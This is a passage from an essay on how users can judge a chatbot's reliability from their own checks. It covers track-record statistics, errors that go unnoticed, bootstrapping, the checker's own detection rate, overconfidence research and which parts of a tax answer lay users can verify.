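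Questions within one chat are not independent, because a chatbot's answer depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Users should therefore test the system the way they normally use it, whether they start a new chat for each question or work in long chats.

The formula also assumes that the test questions come from the same class as the questions the user will later ask, and in the same proportions. Huang mentions a top scientist who takes on only extremely hard problems and so has a worse record than less able colleagues. Users can likewise make their tests of a chatbot too hard by asking trick questions, or too easy by asking only what is easy to look up. If they use published questions, the model may also have learned the answers in training. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions for this reason.

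Last year's client files are a good source of test questions for the bookkeeper. Picking every fifth question before seeing any of the system's answers would come close to what the formula assumes. The lay user might have only three tax questions a year and would need about twenty years to collect 59, so they have to use other people's questions and hope that their own are similar.

### Errors that leave no trace

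Few people test a chatbot this way. Most check an answer only when something seems off, and after some months of use they have a sense of how good the chatbot is. That sense can rest on very little evidence, even if they have read a great many answers.

Suppose a user has received 200 answers, 20 of them wrong. The user checked the 30 that looked odd and found 8 mistakes. It would be wrong to apply that 27 per cent error rate to all the answers, since the overall rate is 10 per cent. It would be more dangerous to assume that the other 170 answers are right because the suspicious ones have been checked. Twelve of those 170, about 7 per cent, are wrong, and the user acts on them without checking. If the user had checked 59 of the 170 at random, they would almost certainly have found at least one mistake.

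How well suspicion filters out wrong answers depends on what those answers look like. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, an AI judge classed about 40 per cent of the failures it examined as near misses, meaning the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element; a second judge put the figure at 32 per cent. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had solved the familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. If a tax answer stated the usual rule correctly but the rule did not apply to the purchase in question, the answer would look normal to a lay user.

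Other errors go unnoticed because they have no visible consequences. Nobody is likely to complain if the lay user claims too little for the laptop, and a user who claims too much will find out only if the tax authority examines the return. Suppose each user in a group has acted on 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and each mistake has a 2 per cent chance of coming to light. About 82 per cent of these users would never discover any of their mistakes, and could truthfully say that they had never noticed a problem.

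If a user would notice only a fraction *d* of the errors, an adapted rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/(*nd*) on the error rate after *n* answers with no noticed errors. With 100 answers and *d* at 2 per cent, the bound is 150 per cent, which rules out nothing. A surgeon counting deaths on the operating table can learn much more from the same number of cases, because hardly any deaths go unnoticed.

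### When the model changes

A record can also go out of date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes a version of this problem that Matthew Frise raised in 2018. Weather forecasting is more reliable than it was twenty years ago, so anyone who calls a belief based on the forecast reliable has to say which period they mean. That change took decades, but Magnus calls chatbots "moving targets" because a company may adjust one at any time, even between major updates.

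In July 2026, Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select their questions. By the time they scored the models, Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they left 3.5 Flash out of the results. A user who had spent the summer checking the older model's answers would have been relying on a different model in the autumn.

Newer versions are often better. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try, and its successor, Fable 5.2, answered 93 per cent. But a user can't assume that a version that is better on average is also better on tax. Suppose the bookkeeper has 59 clean checks, 40 of them from before an update. If only the 19 checks on the new version count, the upper bound rises from 5 per cent to nearly 15. Discarding the other 40 seems excessive, because successive versions usually have a lot in common.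 With the Bayesian method, the bookkeeper could include the old checks in the prior at a reduced weight, but would have to explain how they chose the weight.

Retrying a famous mistake is a particularly bad way to test whether a system has improved. Magnus points out that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people publicly ridiculed, the company may have improved the chatbot in general or fixed only that failure.

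### Where the user's knowledge runs out

Even a careful record of checks on a current model may not extend to the questions that matter most to the user, which are the ones they cannot answer themselves. Magnus thinks that spot checks work for ordinary sources because readers can assume the author's expertise extends beyond what they checked, and that this assumption fails for chatbots. Someone who knows a little about the history of Venice and finds a book accurate on all of it will trust the book on the rest, because it would be a coincidence if the author's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. A chatbot, he argues, has no expertise in the usual sense, so being right on one topic is little indication that it will be right on the next.

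Magnus's example is the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that appears in only a handful of papers, all his own. The thesis is related to the argument from inductive risk, which is widely discussed in philosophy of science. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the thesis directly, it replied that it had no information. When he asked about inductive risk first and then about its connection with the thesis, it produced several paragraphs, often terrible ones. One answer said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the label itself shows to be wrong. Other answers named people called James, Rudner and Douglas, so they could sound plausible. ChatGPT's answer on inductive risk could be quite good. A reader who knew about inductive risk and used it as a spot check would therefore have been encouraged to believe a made-up account of the thesis, and asking the test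 question in the same chat helped produce that account.

Magnus used ChatGPT 3.5, and the example worked throughout 2023. Current models are far more accurate, but the study by Kelly and colleagues suggests that they can still fail on one question while answering closely related ones correctly. For each of the twelve best models, the researchers looked at the families of four questions in which it had made any mistake. In 61 to 85 per cent of these families, all the mistakes were on one question, and the model had answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A user who had checked those three questions six times each would have seen 18 correct answers in a row before reaching the one that failed.

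On the other hand, the best models rarely get these questions wrong on a single try, so a user who trusts the system on one more question than the evidence strictly supports will usually get a true answer. But the questions needed no specialist knowledge, so the study cannot show whether accuracy falls on more obscure parts of a subject, where Magnus found his example.

There is some reason to expect that an AI system will tend to be less reliable on roughly the same tax questions that a lay user knows too little to check. Lay people mostly know the rules that newspapers, employers and friends repeat every year, and the system's training text probably states those rules thousands of times. Rare exceptions are unfamiliar to the user and thinly covered in the training text. A bookkeeper is less exposed to undetected errors because they know many of the exceptions.

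But a lay user can also spot-check the system on questions they could not have answered themselves, by looking up the right answers afterwards. The track record would then include unfamiliar topics, and the user would not need to assume anything about where the system's knowledge ends. So Magnus's argument is strong against testing a chatbot on familiar topics and relying on it for unfamiliar ones, but weaker against track records in general. Spot checks still cannot cover questions whose answers the user has no other way to find, and a lay user may have many of those.

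### What people infer from a few answers

Most users rely on intuition to judge whether an AI system that handles one task well will handle another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

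For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. They were more likely to change it after a wrong answer, with a program trained on their judgements estimating the chance of a revision at 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one. Some of the inferences people drew were mistaken. Llama 2, a model of the time, correctly tracked which position one football player ended up in after a series of swaps. This made people more confident that it could do the same for her teammate, but it got the teammate's position wrong.

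The researchers used their program to compare people's expectations with the results of eight models. Expectations fitted GPT-4 best for users willing to rely on a model at 50 per cent confidence, but worst for users who wanted 99 per cent. The scores at 99 per cent were close, however, with 0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best, a much weaker model called Alpaca. The models are now outdated, and each judgement was based on a single observed answer.

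Vafa and colleagues also explain how a more capable system can serve its users worse, and their explanation does not depend on the models of 2024. One hypothetical system can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users of the first soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic, so all their answers are right. Users of the second see it handle multivariable calculus, assume it can also do single-variable calculus, and get wrong answers there. If they ask for all three equally often, a third of their answers are wrong, so user-system reliability is lower than with the first system even though system reliability is higher.

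Those users assume that whatever is easy for people is easy for a machine. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) studied this assumption in an experiment reported in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems and found that its success was unrelated to how hard people found them. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on the problems that people found hard, lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem, and gained more when it solved a hard one.

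In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times between a person and the AI, learning after each choice whether the one they had picked had succeeded. The AI solved 66 per cent of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. Yet 34 per cent of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and a human-like manner, compared with 15 per cent when it was presented as a plain "black box". The groups were small, with fewer than 60 people each, but many participants drew the wrong conclusion from plentiful, accurate feedback.

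In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images, with its accuracy fixed for each task. People who finished one task ten points more confident in the AI began the next three to four points more confident. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational and think users should start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because doing well at grammar is at least some evidence of general competence. But it is weak evidence, and a user who has checked only grammar has no record of how well the AI plans travel.

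Within a single task, the participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as probability theory prescribes. People may also draw less from an AI's record than from a person's. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of results and attributed them to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better success rate raised people's expectations most when they thought it was the human's. So users may have too little confidence in an AI on a task they have checked and too much on one they haven't. Keeping a separate written tally for each kind of question avoids both problems.

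### Bootstrapping

The tally is worth something only if the user checks the system's answers against another source. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with a driver called Roxanne, who has no evidence that her fuel gauge works and no other way of telling how much fuel she has. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes her reasoning over ten days. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. Because this belief matches the reading, she counts the gauge as right. After ten days of this she has a flawless record for the gauge and concludes that it is reliable.

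Nearly everyone agrees that Roxanne has learned nothing about her gauge. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping. A lay user does the same if they ask a chatbot 59 tax questions, believe every answer and count 59 successes. They could apply the formula to get an error rate of at most 5 per cent, but they would get the same result for any system, including one that made up every answer.

The case is philosophically awkward because each step seems legitimate under Goldman's reliabilism. If the gauge works, a reliable process produced Roxanne's belief about the tank. Combining two beliefs and generalising from ten cases are also reliable kinds of reasoning, so her conclusion should be justified. Stewart Cohen pointed out in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a person can gain justified beliefs from a source without first having reason to think the source reliable. This includes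 the view that people may believe testimony by default.

Philosophers disagree about where Roxanne goes wrong. Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that she should not have trusted an unverified gauge in the first place. He thinks her later steps are hard to reject. If she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, she can hardly remain undecided about whether the gauge is right. And if she is justified in believing that it was right ten times out of ten, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it is reliable. But James Van Cleve has argued that if people need evidence that a source is reliable before they can trust it, even when the source is their own eyes or memory, they will be justified in believing very little.

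Others keep the first step and look for a fault in the procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one proposal is that Roxanne's procedure is a "no-lose investigation", which could never have counted against the gauge whatever it read. Jonathan Weisberg suggests that the fault is feedback. The readings alone do little to support the claim that the gauge works. Her beliefs about the tank appear to support it much better, but she got those beliefs only from the readings. Weisberg would ban all reasoning of this type. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that a complete ban is neither justified nor desirable, and that fairly modest restrictions are enough.

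A user who has to defend relying on an AI system doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the 59 successes don't justify that reliance under any of these diagnoses. The user can also apply the idea of a no-lose investigation to each check by asking what would have led them to mark the answer wrong. If nothing would have, the check does not count.

Passing that test is necessary but not enough. Suppose the lay user asks each question twice and marks an answer correct if the two replies agree. This check can fail, so it is not a no-lose investigation, but what it measures is consistency. Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the models' shortfall on their strictest measure came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. If the model gives the same wrong answer each time, asking again will only make it look better. (Asking a second AI system helps only so far as the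 two make different mistakes.)

Circularity is also easy to overlook in everyday use. The lay user may check this year's answer against a rule they remember from the same chatbot's answer last year. Or they may find the tax authority's page on business equipment, decide it is too long, and ask the chatbot to summarise it. If the summary agrees with the original answer, both still come from the chatbot, and the user has not checked either against the page itself.

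## Knowing how good one's own checking is

A lay user who checks a chatbot's answers against the tax authority's page will still misjudge some of them. They may apply a rule about companies to the self-employed and accept a wrong answer, or misread an exception and reject a right one. The resulting track record is a list of the user's own verdicts, so nobody can work out the system's accuracy from it without some idea of how often those verdicts are right.

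### Correcting a record for the checker's mistakes

The calculation needs four quantities:

- *a*, the system's true accuracy on the questions checked;
- *s*, the share of its correct answers that the user accepts;
- *d*, the detection rate, which is the share of its wrong answers that the user recognises as wrong;
- *q*, the share of all its answers that the user accepts.

The user sees only *q*. It is made up of correct answers rightly accepted and wrong answers that slipped through:

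*q* = *as* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*).

Solving for the accuracy gives

*a* = (*q* + *d* − 1)/(*s* + *d* − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Take a user who accepted 92 of 100 answers and who accepts 95 per cent of correct ones. What that record implies depends on the detection rate. (The margins of error treat *s* and *d* as known exactly.)

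| Detection rate | Implied accuracy | Margin of error with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | ±6 points |
| 50% | 93% | ±12 points |
| 30% | 88% | ±21 points |
| 20% | 80% | ±35 points |
| 10% | 40% | more than ±100 points |

A bookkeeper who catches nine errors in ten could use this record to claim about 96 per cent accuracy. A lay user who catches three in ten could claim only 88 per cent from the same record, which falls short of a 95 per cent standard. The lay user's figure is also much less certain, because dividing the errors found by a low catch rate magnifies chance variation in the sample.

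If *s* + *d* = 1, the user is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. The share of answers they accept is then the same however accurate the system is, so their record is no evidence of how accurate it is. Someone who accepts any answer that sounds professional may be in this position without noticing, since their tally looks like anyone else's.

A run of checks that finds no errors is also weaker evidence if the user misses some errors. For a user who catches every error, 59 clean checks put a ceiling of 5 per cent on the error rate. The ceiling rises to 5.5 per cent if the user catches 90 per cent of errors, and to about 16.5 per cent if the user catches 30 per cent.

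Users can also reject too many correct answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to turn down AI advice they should have taken. If such a user accepts only 80 per cent of correct answers and rejects 90 per cent of wrong ones, a system that is right 96 per cent of the time will seem to be right 77 per cent of the time.

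### The competence regress

Few users have an estimate of *d* for the formula. They cannot get one from their own records, because an error they missed looks like a correct answer. To find out how many tax errors they miss, it seems they would need to know the rules that would have let them catch those errors.

Such a user lacks what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls reflective knowledge. Sosa compares believing with archery. A shot is "apt" if it hits the target because of the archer's skill, and a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. He calls an apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. In *Knowing Full Well* (2011), he imagines a huntress who has to choose her shots as well as make them. If she can't tell which targets are within her range, she may hit one through skill but be lucky to have picked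 a target she could hit. A bookkeeper who knows the rule about the laptop has animal knowledge of it. If they also know that they are good at questions about equipment and poor at questions about foreign property, they have reflective knowledge and can tell which of their own verdicts to trust.

A defence needs something close to this, because a user who offers their checks as evidence implies that they are good at checking. But this requirement could lead to a regress. If a user's verdict about tax is not good enough until they have competently judged their own competence, that second judgement would seem to need a third, and so on. Hilary Kornblith raised this problem in *On Reflection* (2012), arguing that reflection is one more mental process that may be reliable or unreliable, so if unexamined beliefs are suspect, unexamined beliefs about one's own beliefs are no better.

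Sosa can reply that the second judgement has to be competent but nobody has to certify it. The huntress needs a good sense of distance but no theory of it. This is Goldman's view of justification applied one level up, and it has the same drawback for anyone who has to give reasons, since the huntress may be unable to say how she knows that her sense of distance is good. Sosa also allows a person's beliefs about the world and about their own faculties to support one another, without any of them coming first. That may be the best anyone can do for memory or eyesight, but it is a poor defence of a user's skill at checking tax answers, because someone who is wrong about both the rules and their own grasp of them can still have consistent beliefs.

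A more practical reply is that each check often takes more ordinary skills than the one before. Judging a tax answer from scratch takes expertise, but marking someone's verdicts against an official list of solutions takes careful reading, and counting the matches takes arithmetic. After two or three steps, the checking depends on abilities that the tax inspector shares and has no reason to question. That is enough for a defence, which has to reach something both sides accept rather than certainty. This works as long as somebody has a list of solutions and the user can tell which solution goes with which question.

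### Cognitive islands

In some subjects, it takes expertise to recognise expertise. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls these subjects "cognitive islands" in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018). A subject is an island if people without expertise have no test of skill in it that they can apply themselves, and it has no link to another subject that does have such a test. Car repair is not an island, because any driver can see whether the engine starts. Aerodynamics is not one either, because passengers can see that aircraft fly, even though few could follow the equations. Moral and aesthetic judgement are more plausible candidates.

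Users can check tax answers independently too, since authorities publish rules and worked examples and eventually accept or reject a return. But people also ask chatbots whether a poem is any good, or whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother. For these questions, a user can count how often they agreed with the chatbot, which gives *q*, but they have no independent way to find *s* or *d*.

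Nguyen thinks a novice on an island has some resources for finding good guidance, but risks falling into a trap he calls a runaway echo chamber. A person with poor judgement picks a poor guide, whose teaching makes their judgement worse, and then uses that worse judgement to pick the next one. A poet with a weakness for clichés might try several chatbots, keep the one that praises the clichés, and write more of them, all the while feeling that their critical eye was improving. Such a user can say what they like about a chatbot, but cannot defend a figure for its reliability.

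### How people judge their own results with a chatbot

Logic problems have an answer key, so researchers can compare what people think they got right with what they did get right. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, did this in two online studies. (The journal *Computers in Human Behavior* published the work in 2026 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*.)

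In the first study, 246 people in the United States solved 20 multiple-choice problems from the Law School Admission Test, which call for logical reasoning but no knowledge of law. Each problem appeared next to a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, and participants had to send at least one message about it before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated their total score. On average, they answered 12.98 problems correctly but estimated 16.50. Their actual average was much higher than the 9.45 scored by 3,543 people who had solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study, and slightly lower than the 13.65 scored by ChatGPT alone.

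Their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. On a scale of 0 to 100, it averaged 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. When a correct and an incorrect answer from the same person were compared, the correct one had the higher rating about 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. For someone checking an AI system, this is a worse problem than the inflated totals, because a user who always guesses four points too high can subtract four but still won't know which answers to recheck.

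Some of the inflation came from participants overrating ChatGPT. They thought it would have solved about 18 problems on its own, about four more than it did. They thought they would have solved 11.6 without it, about two more than the comparison group solved.

The earlier comparison group had taken part under different conditions, so Fernandes and colleagues recruited a new one for the second study. Of the study's 452 participants, 245 used ChatGPT and 207 did not. Both groups expected a small bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

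| Group | Correct out of 20 | Estimated | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.9 |

Koch concludes from this research that AI widens the gap between performance and self-assessment. The first study fits this conclusion, but the second, which has the better comparison group, does not, because people in it overestimated their scores by nearly four points with or without the chatbot. The ChatGPT group made fewer mistakes, though, so the same overestimate meant that it expected a smaller share of them. The unaided group got about 10.3 problems wrong and expected to have got 6.4 wrong, or 62 per cent of the true number. The ChatGPT group got 6.7 wrong and expected 2.9, or 43 per cent.

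Participants who said they understood the technology better overestimated themselves slightly more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, went further in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*: "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence." The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so literacy scores accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. Participants also rated their own literacy, so people who think well of their abilities may have rated both their literacy and their performance highly. The finding is good evidence that knowing how chatbots work does not make a person a good judge of their results, but weak evidence that such knowledge does harm.

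The studies used one type of problem and a model from May 2024 that got about a third of the answers wrong. A current model would probably solve nearly all the problems, in which case an estimate of 17 might be too low. The studies also made people consult the chatbot on every question, which users don't do in everyday life.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that students who scored in the bottom quarter on a test placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile, about 50 points too high (*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, 2026). They argued that this happens because doing a task well and recognising a good performance require the same skills. If they are right, the lay users who miss the most errors in an AI system's output are also the least likely to realise it.

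Critics think the pattern is largely a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone, whatever their skill, guessed that they were at the 62nd percentile. The bottom quarter, who are really at about the 12th on average, would overestimate by 50 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate by 26. The famous graph would appear even though everyone had the same insight into their own ability. Luck adds to the effect, because the people with the lowest scores on a given day include many who did worse than usual. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski made a similar argument in 2020. In support of the pattern, Fernandes and colleagues cite two later large replications, one of which supplied their 3,543 unaided participants.

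Fernandes and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by estimating a bias shared by everyone in a group and a noise term, which has to be above 1 for low performers to be worse at judging themselves. The noise term was 1.78 among the unaided people in the earlier study and 1.01 among the ChatGPT users. The second study gave a similar contrast (1.53 and 1.13). Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappears when people use AI. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, goes further and says that low and high performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts. However, the raw figures from the first study show that the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. ChatGPT also brought most scores into a narrow range, which left little difference in skill to detect, and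 Fernandes and colleagues accept that it may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware.

A user defending their own checks doesn't need to settle this dispute. Among the ChatGPT users, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.32 in one study and 0.34 in the other, so a person's estimate of how well they did is weak evidence of their actual performance. The explanation given by critics of the effect also depends on people's estimates being only loosely related to their skill.

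### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A careful checker who cannot tell whether an answer is right withholds judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people largely stop doing this when an AI answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's kit, and chose the questions and the model so that the AI's answers were nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it.

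A later experiment also measured confidence. Without AI, participants were right 28 per cent of the time and rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100, very close to their accuracy. With AI, they were right 10 per cent of the time and rated their confidence at 75.9. In another version, participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They consulted the AI less and got more answers right than in the first version, but still declined only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people with the same incentives and no AI.

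Because the advice was wrong by design, these figures do not show how overconfident people are with a system that is usually right. They are directly relevant to the detection rate, which is about what people do when an answer is wrong. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found something similar with an AI that was wrong about half the time. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), access to the AI raised people's confidence, and when it was wrong, they were 15 percentage points less accurate than people who had no AI.

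Other results conflict with these. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with and without AI were both overconfident, but the confidence of those with AI matched their results better. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which AI tools reduced overconfidence, though they sometimes made people's judgements of their own performance less precise. The findings may differ because the quality of the AI's advice differed. An AI answer seems to raise confidence whether it is right or wrong, so people's confidence matches their performance better when the advice is mostly good and worse when it is mostly bad. If so, users can't tell from feeling confident whether the advice they are getting is mostly good or mostly bad.

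Practice does not reliably help people judge their own accuracy. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people through three rounds of problem-solving. On one complex problem, their confidence rose from 63.6 to 93.8 per cent while their accuracy fell from 50.0 to 47.8 per cent. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks when it saved 7.5, and that using the AI made them overestimate the time saved even more. There is still little direct evidence on chatbots and self-assessment. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning* reviewed 60 studies and found only one that measured how accurately learners judged themselves, and that study did not use generative AI.

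### A checker's skill can fade

A user who has measured their detection rate may not be able to rely on the figure for long, because skills can fade with AI use. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that doing well with AI does not mean keeping the skill to do well without it. In a school experiment with almost a thousand pupils, those who could use a GPT-4 tutor however they liked got practice grades 48 per cent higher than a control group, but did 17 per cent worse than that group in an exam without the tutor. Experienced people may be affected too. After endoscopists began routinely using AI to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, the share of colonoscopies without AI that found at least one fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. That study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

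The evidence on how working with AI affects people's own skills is mixed. Customer-support agents kept part of their gains when their AI assistant went down. In a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers, the seniors did better afterwards on a task without AI, while the juniors showed no average gain. So a bookkeeper who lets the system handle every routine purchase for two years should probably not keep quoting the detection rate they measured at the start. The system may have improved while the bookkeeper's ability to catch its remaining errors declined.

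### Testing the checker

The most direct remedy is to test the user on answers that somebody else has already marked. Ordinary use of a good system provides too few errors for this. If the system is right 95 per cent of the time, 100 answers contain about five mistakes, and a user who catches four of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. It is better to plant errors. The bookkeeper could write 80 answers, 40 right and 40 wrong, and ask the lay user to judge which are which.

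Say the lay user accepts 38 of the 40 right answers and catches 12 of the 40 wrong ones. That gives *s* = 95 per cent and *d* = 30 per cent, with a plausible range for *d* of 17 to 47 per cent. A record with 92 per cent of answers accepted then implies that the system is right between about 74 and 93 per cent of the time, before allowing for chance variation in the record. The range is wide, but the lay user can defend it, which they could not do if they knew only that 92 per cent of the answers had looked fine to them. An expert who has never been tested may have a much higher detection rate but less evidence of how good their checking is.

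The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because a person's success at catching wrong sums is little evidence that they would notice a rule that does not apply. People who know that half the answers are wrong will also check more carefully than usual, so the result is best treated as an upper limit on how well they catch errors in ordinary work.

Users should write down the results of such tests, because feedback alone may not change how they behave. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a faulty AI still reduced participants' accuracy even though they received a reward and feedback on each item.

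Predicting one's score before seeing the marks takes almost no extra effort. A user who expects to catch 30 of the 40 planted errors but catches 12 learns from the comparison how far to discount their own impression next time. Participants in the second study by Fernandes and colleagues had a financial reason to estimate accurately, but they took only one test and so had no earlier misestimate to learn from.

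Another kind of feedback can help people keep practising a skill when an AI could do the work for them. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on fractions with 704 people, most of whom practised with an AI assistant. Between problems, some saw messages about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that people would ask for complete answers and raised their odds of success on a later test without AI by about half.

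Pausing to reflect before accepting an answer can help users catch more errors. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave reasoning tasks to 342 students at a Chinese university, some working alone and others with ChatGPT. Students who used ChatGPT as usual accepted 62.4 per cent of its wrong recommendations, while those who completed a short reflection exercise before their final answer accepted 39.7 per cent. The effect is large for such a small change, but the study covers one university and a single session, and users may start to treat the exercise as a formality once they have repeated it many times.

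Explaining an answer without help tests whether the user understands it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's finding that people feel they know how bicycles and zips work until they have to explain them in detail, when their confidence falls sharply. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and a chatbot's ready-made explanation makes it easy to fall into. In *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition*, Maier (2026) argues that the quality of a result misleads people about their own competence especially when they cannot explain, reproduce or justify the result themselves. Daniela Fernandes has suggested that chatbots should ask users to explain their reasoning, but her team did not test the idea.

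For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, so the video checks their understanding rather than who wrote the paper. However, a rehearsed talk can hide gaps in understanding, and questions from another expert would be a harder test.

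Failing to explain an answer is stronger evidence that a user can't check it than succeeding is that they can. The lay user could close the chat and correctly explain that only the business share of the laptop counts, because only that share is a cost of running the business. They would understand the rule but still not know whether it applies to this purchase. Asking what would make the answer wrong is a better test. The bookkeeper can list the cases in which the cost has to be spread over several years and explain why the designer's laptop is not one of them, while the lay user cannot name any such case.

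## What experts and lay users can verify

The lay user cannot name an exception to the rule about the laptop, but does know what the laptop cost and how much of the week they spend working on it. Most answers mix statements that the reader can check with statements that the reader cannot. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave each sort a name while asking how a lay person can choose between experts who disagree. Esoteric statements belong to the experts' subject, and a lay person cannot tell from their own knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside that subject, and a lay person may be able to tell, either at once or later. (The problem is an old one. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone who is only pretending.)

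Goldman calls a statement semantically esoteric if the reader does not understand it, usually for lack of technical vocabulary, and epistemically esoteric if the reader understands it but cannot assess it. A chatbot will put almost anything into plain words on request, but this solves only the vocabulary problem. A lay user who asks for a simpler version of a tax answer will understand it but still be unable to check it.

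Goldman adds that lay people are badly placed to judge how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. So a reader could confirm every supporting statement in an answer and still not know whether the conclusion follows.

### The laptop answer, line by line

Suppose the lay user tells the system that the laptop cost 500 dollars, that half of its use is for work, and that they pay tax at 20 per cent. The system answers in six lines.

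| Line of the answer | The bookkeeper | The lay user |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The laptop cost 500 dollars, and half of its use is for work. | Can check the receipt but has to take the client's word for the use | Knows both |
| 2. Only the share for work counts as a business expense. | Knows the rule | Can look for it in the tax authority's guidance |
| 3. Half of 500 dollars is 250 dollars, which saves 50 dollars in tax. | Can check | Can check the sums |
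| 4. The guidance supports this, in a sentence that the answer quotes. | Can find the sentence and judge whether it covers this case | Can find the sentence |
| 5. The whole 250 dollars is deductible this year. | Can go through the exceptions | Cannot check without knowing the exceptions |
| 6. The tax authority will accept the claim. | Can make a good guess | May find out later |

The lay user does better than the bookkeeper on the first line, because only they know how they use the laptop. But they may not know which facts to mention. For example, if a different rule applies to equipment bought before the business opened, a designer who has never heard of that rule has no reason to give the purchase date.

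The second line is harder to check than it looks, because non-experts misread the guidance that tax authorities write for people without training. Cauble (2026), in *Non-Experts & Informal Tax Guidance*, found that some of their misconceptions were predictable, while others differed from what legal experts might expect. Ordinary words with special legal meanings are a particular danger, because readers who don't know the special meaning think they have understood the sentence. A user who finds the right page has done a real check, but it is less dependable than it feels.

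The fifth line contains no technical terms, and it is much easier to refute than to confirm. A checker can refute it with one exception that fits the designer's case, but confirming it requires knowing all the exceptions, or at least where to find a complete list.

An answer that never mentions exceptions is even worse for lay users, because it gives them nothing to look up. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a system's answers about their own papers. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The expert called it "accurate but incomplete" because it left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons for improving the array. A reader who checked the answer sentence by sentence would have found nothing wrong.

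### Answers that become checkable later

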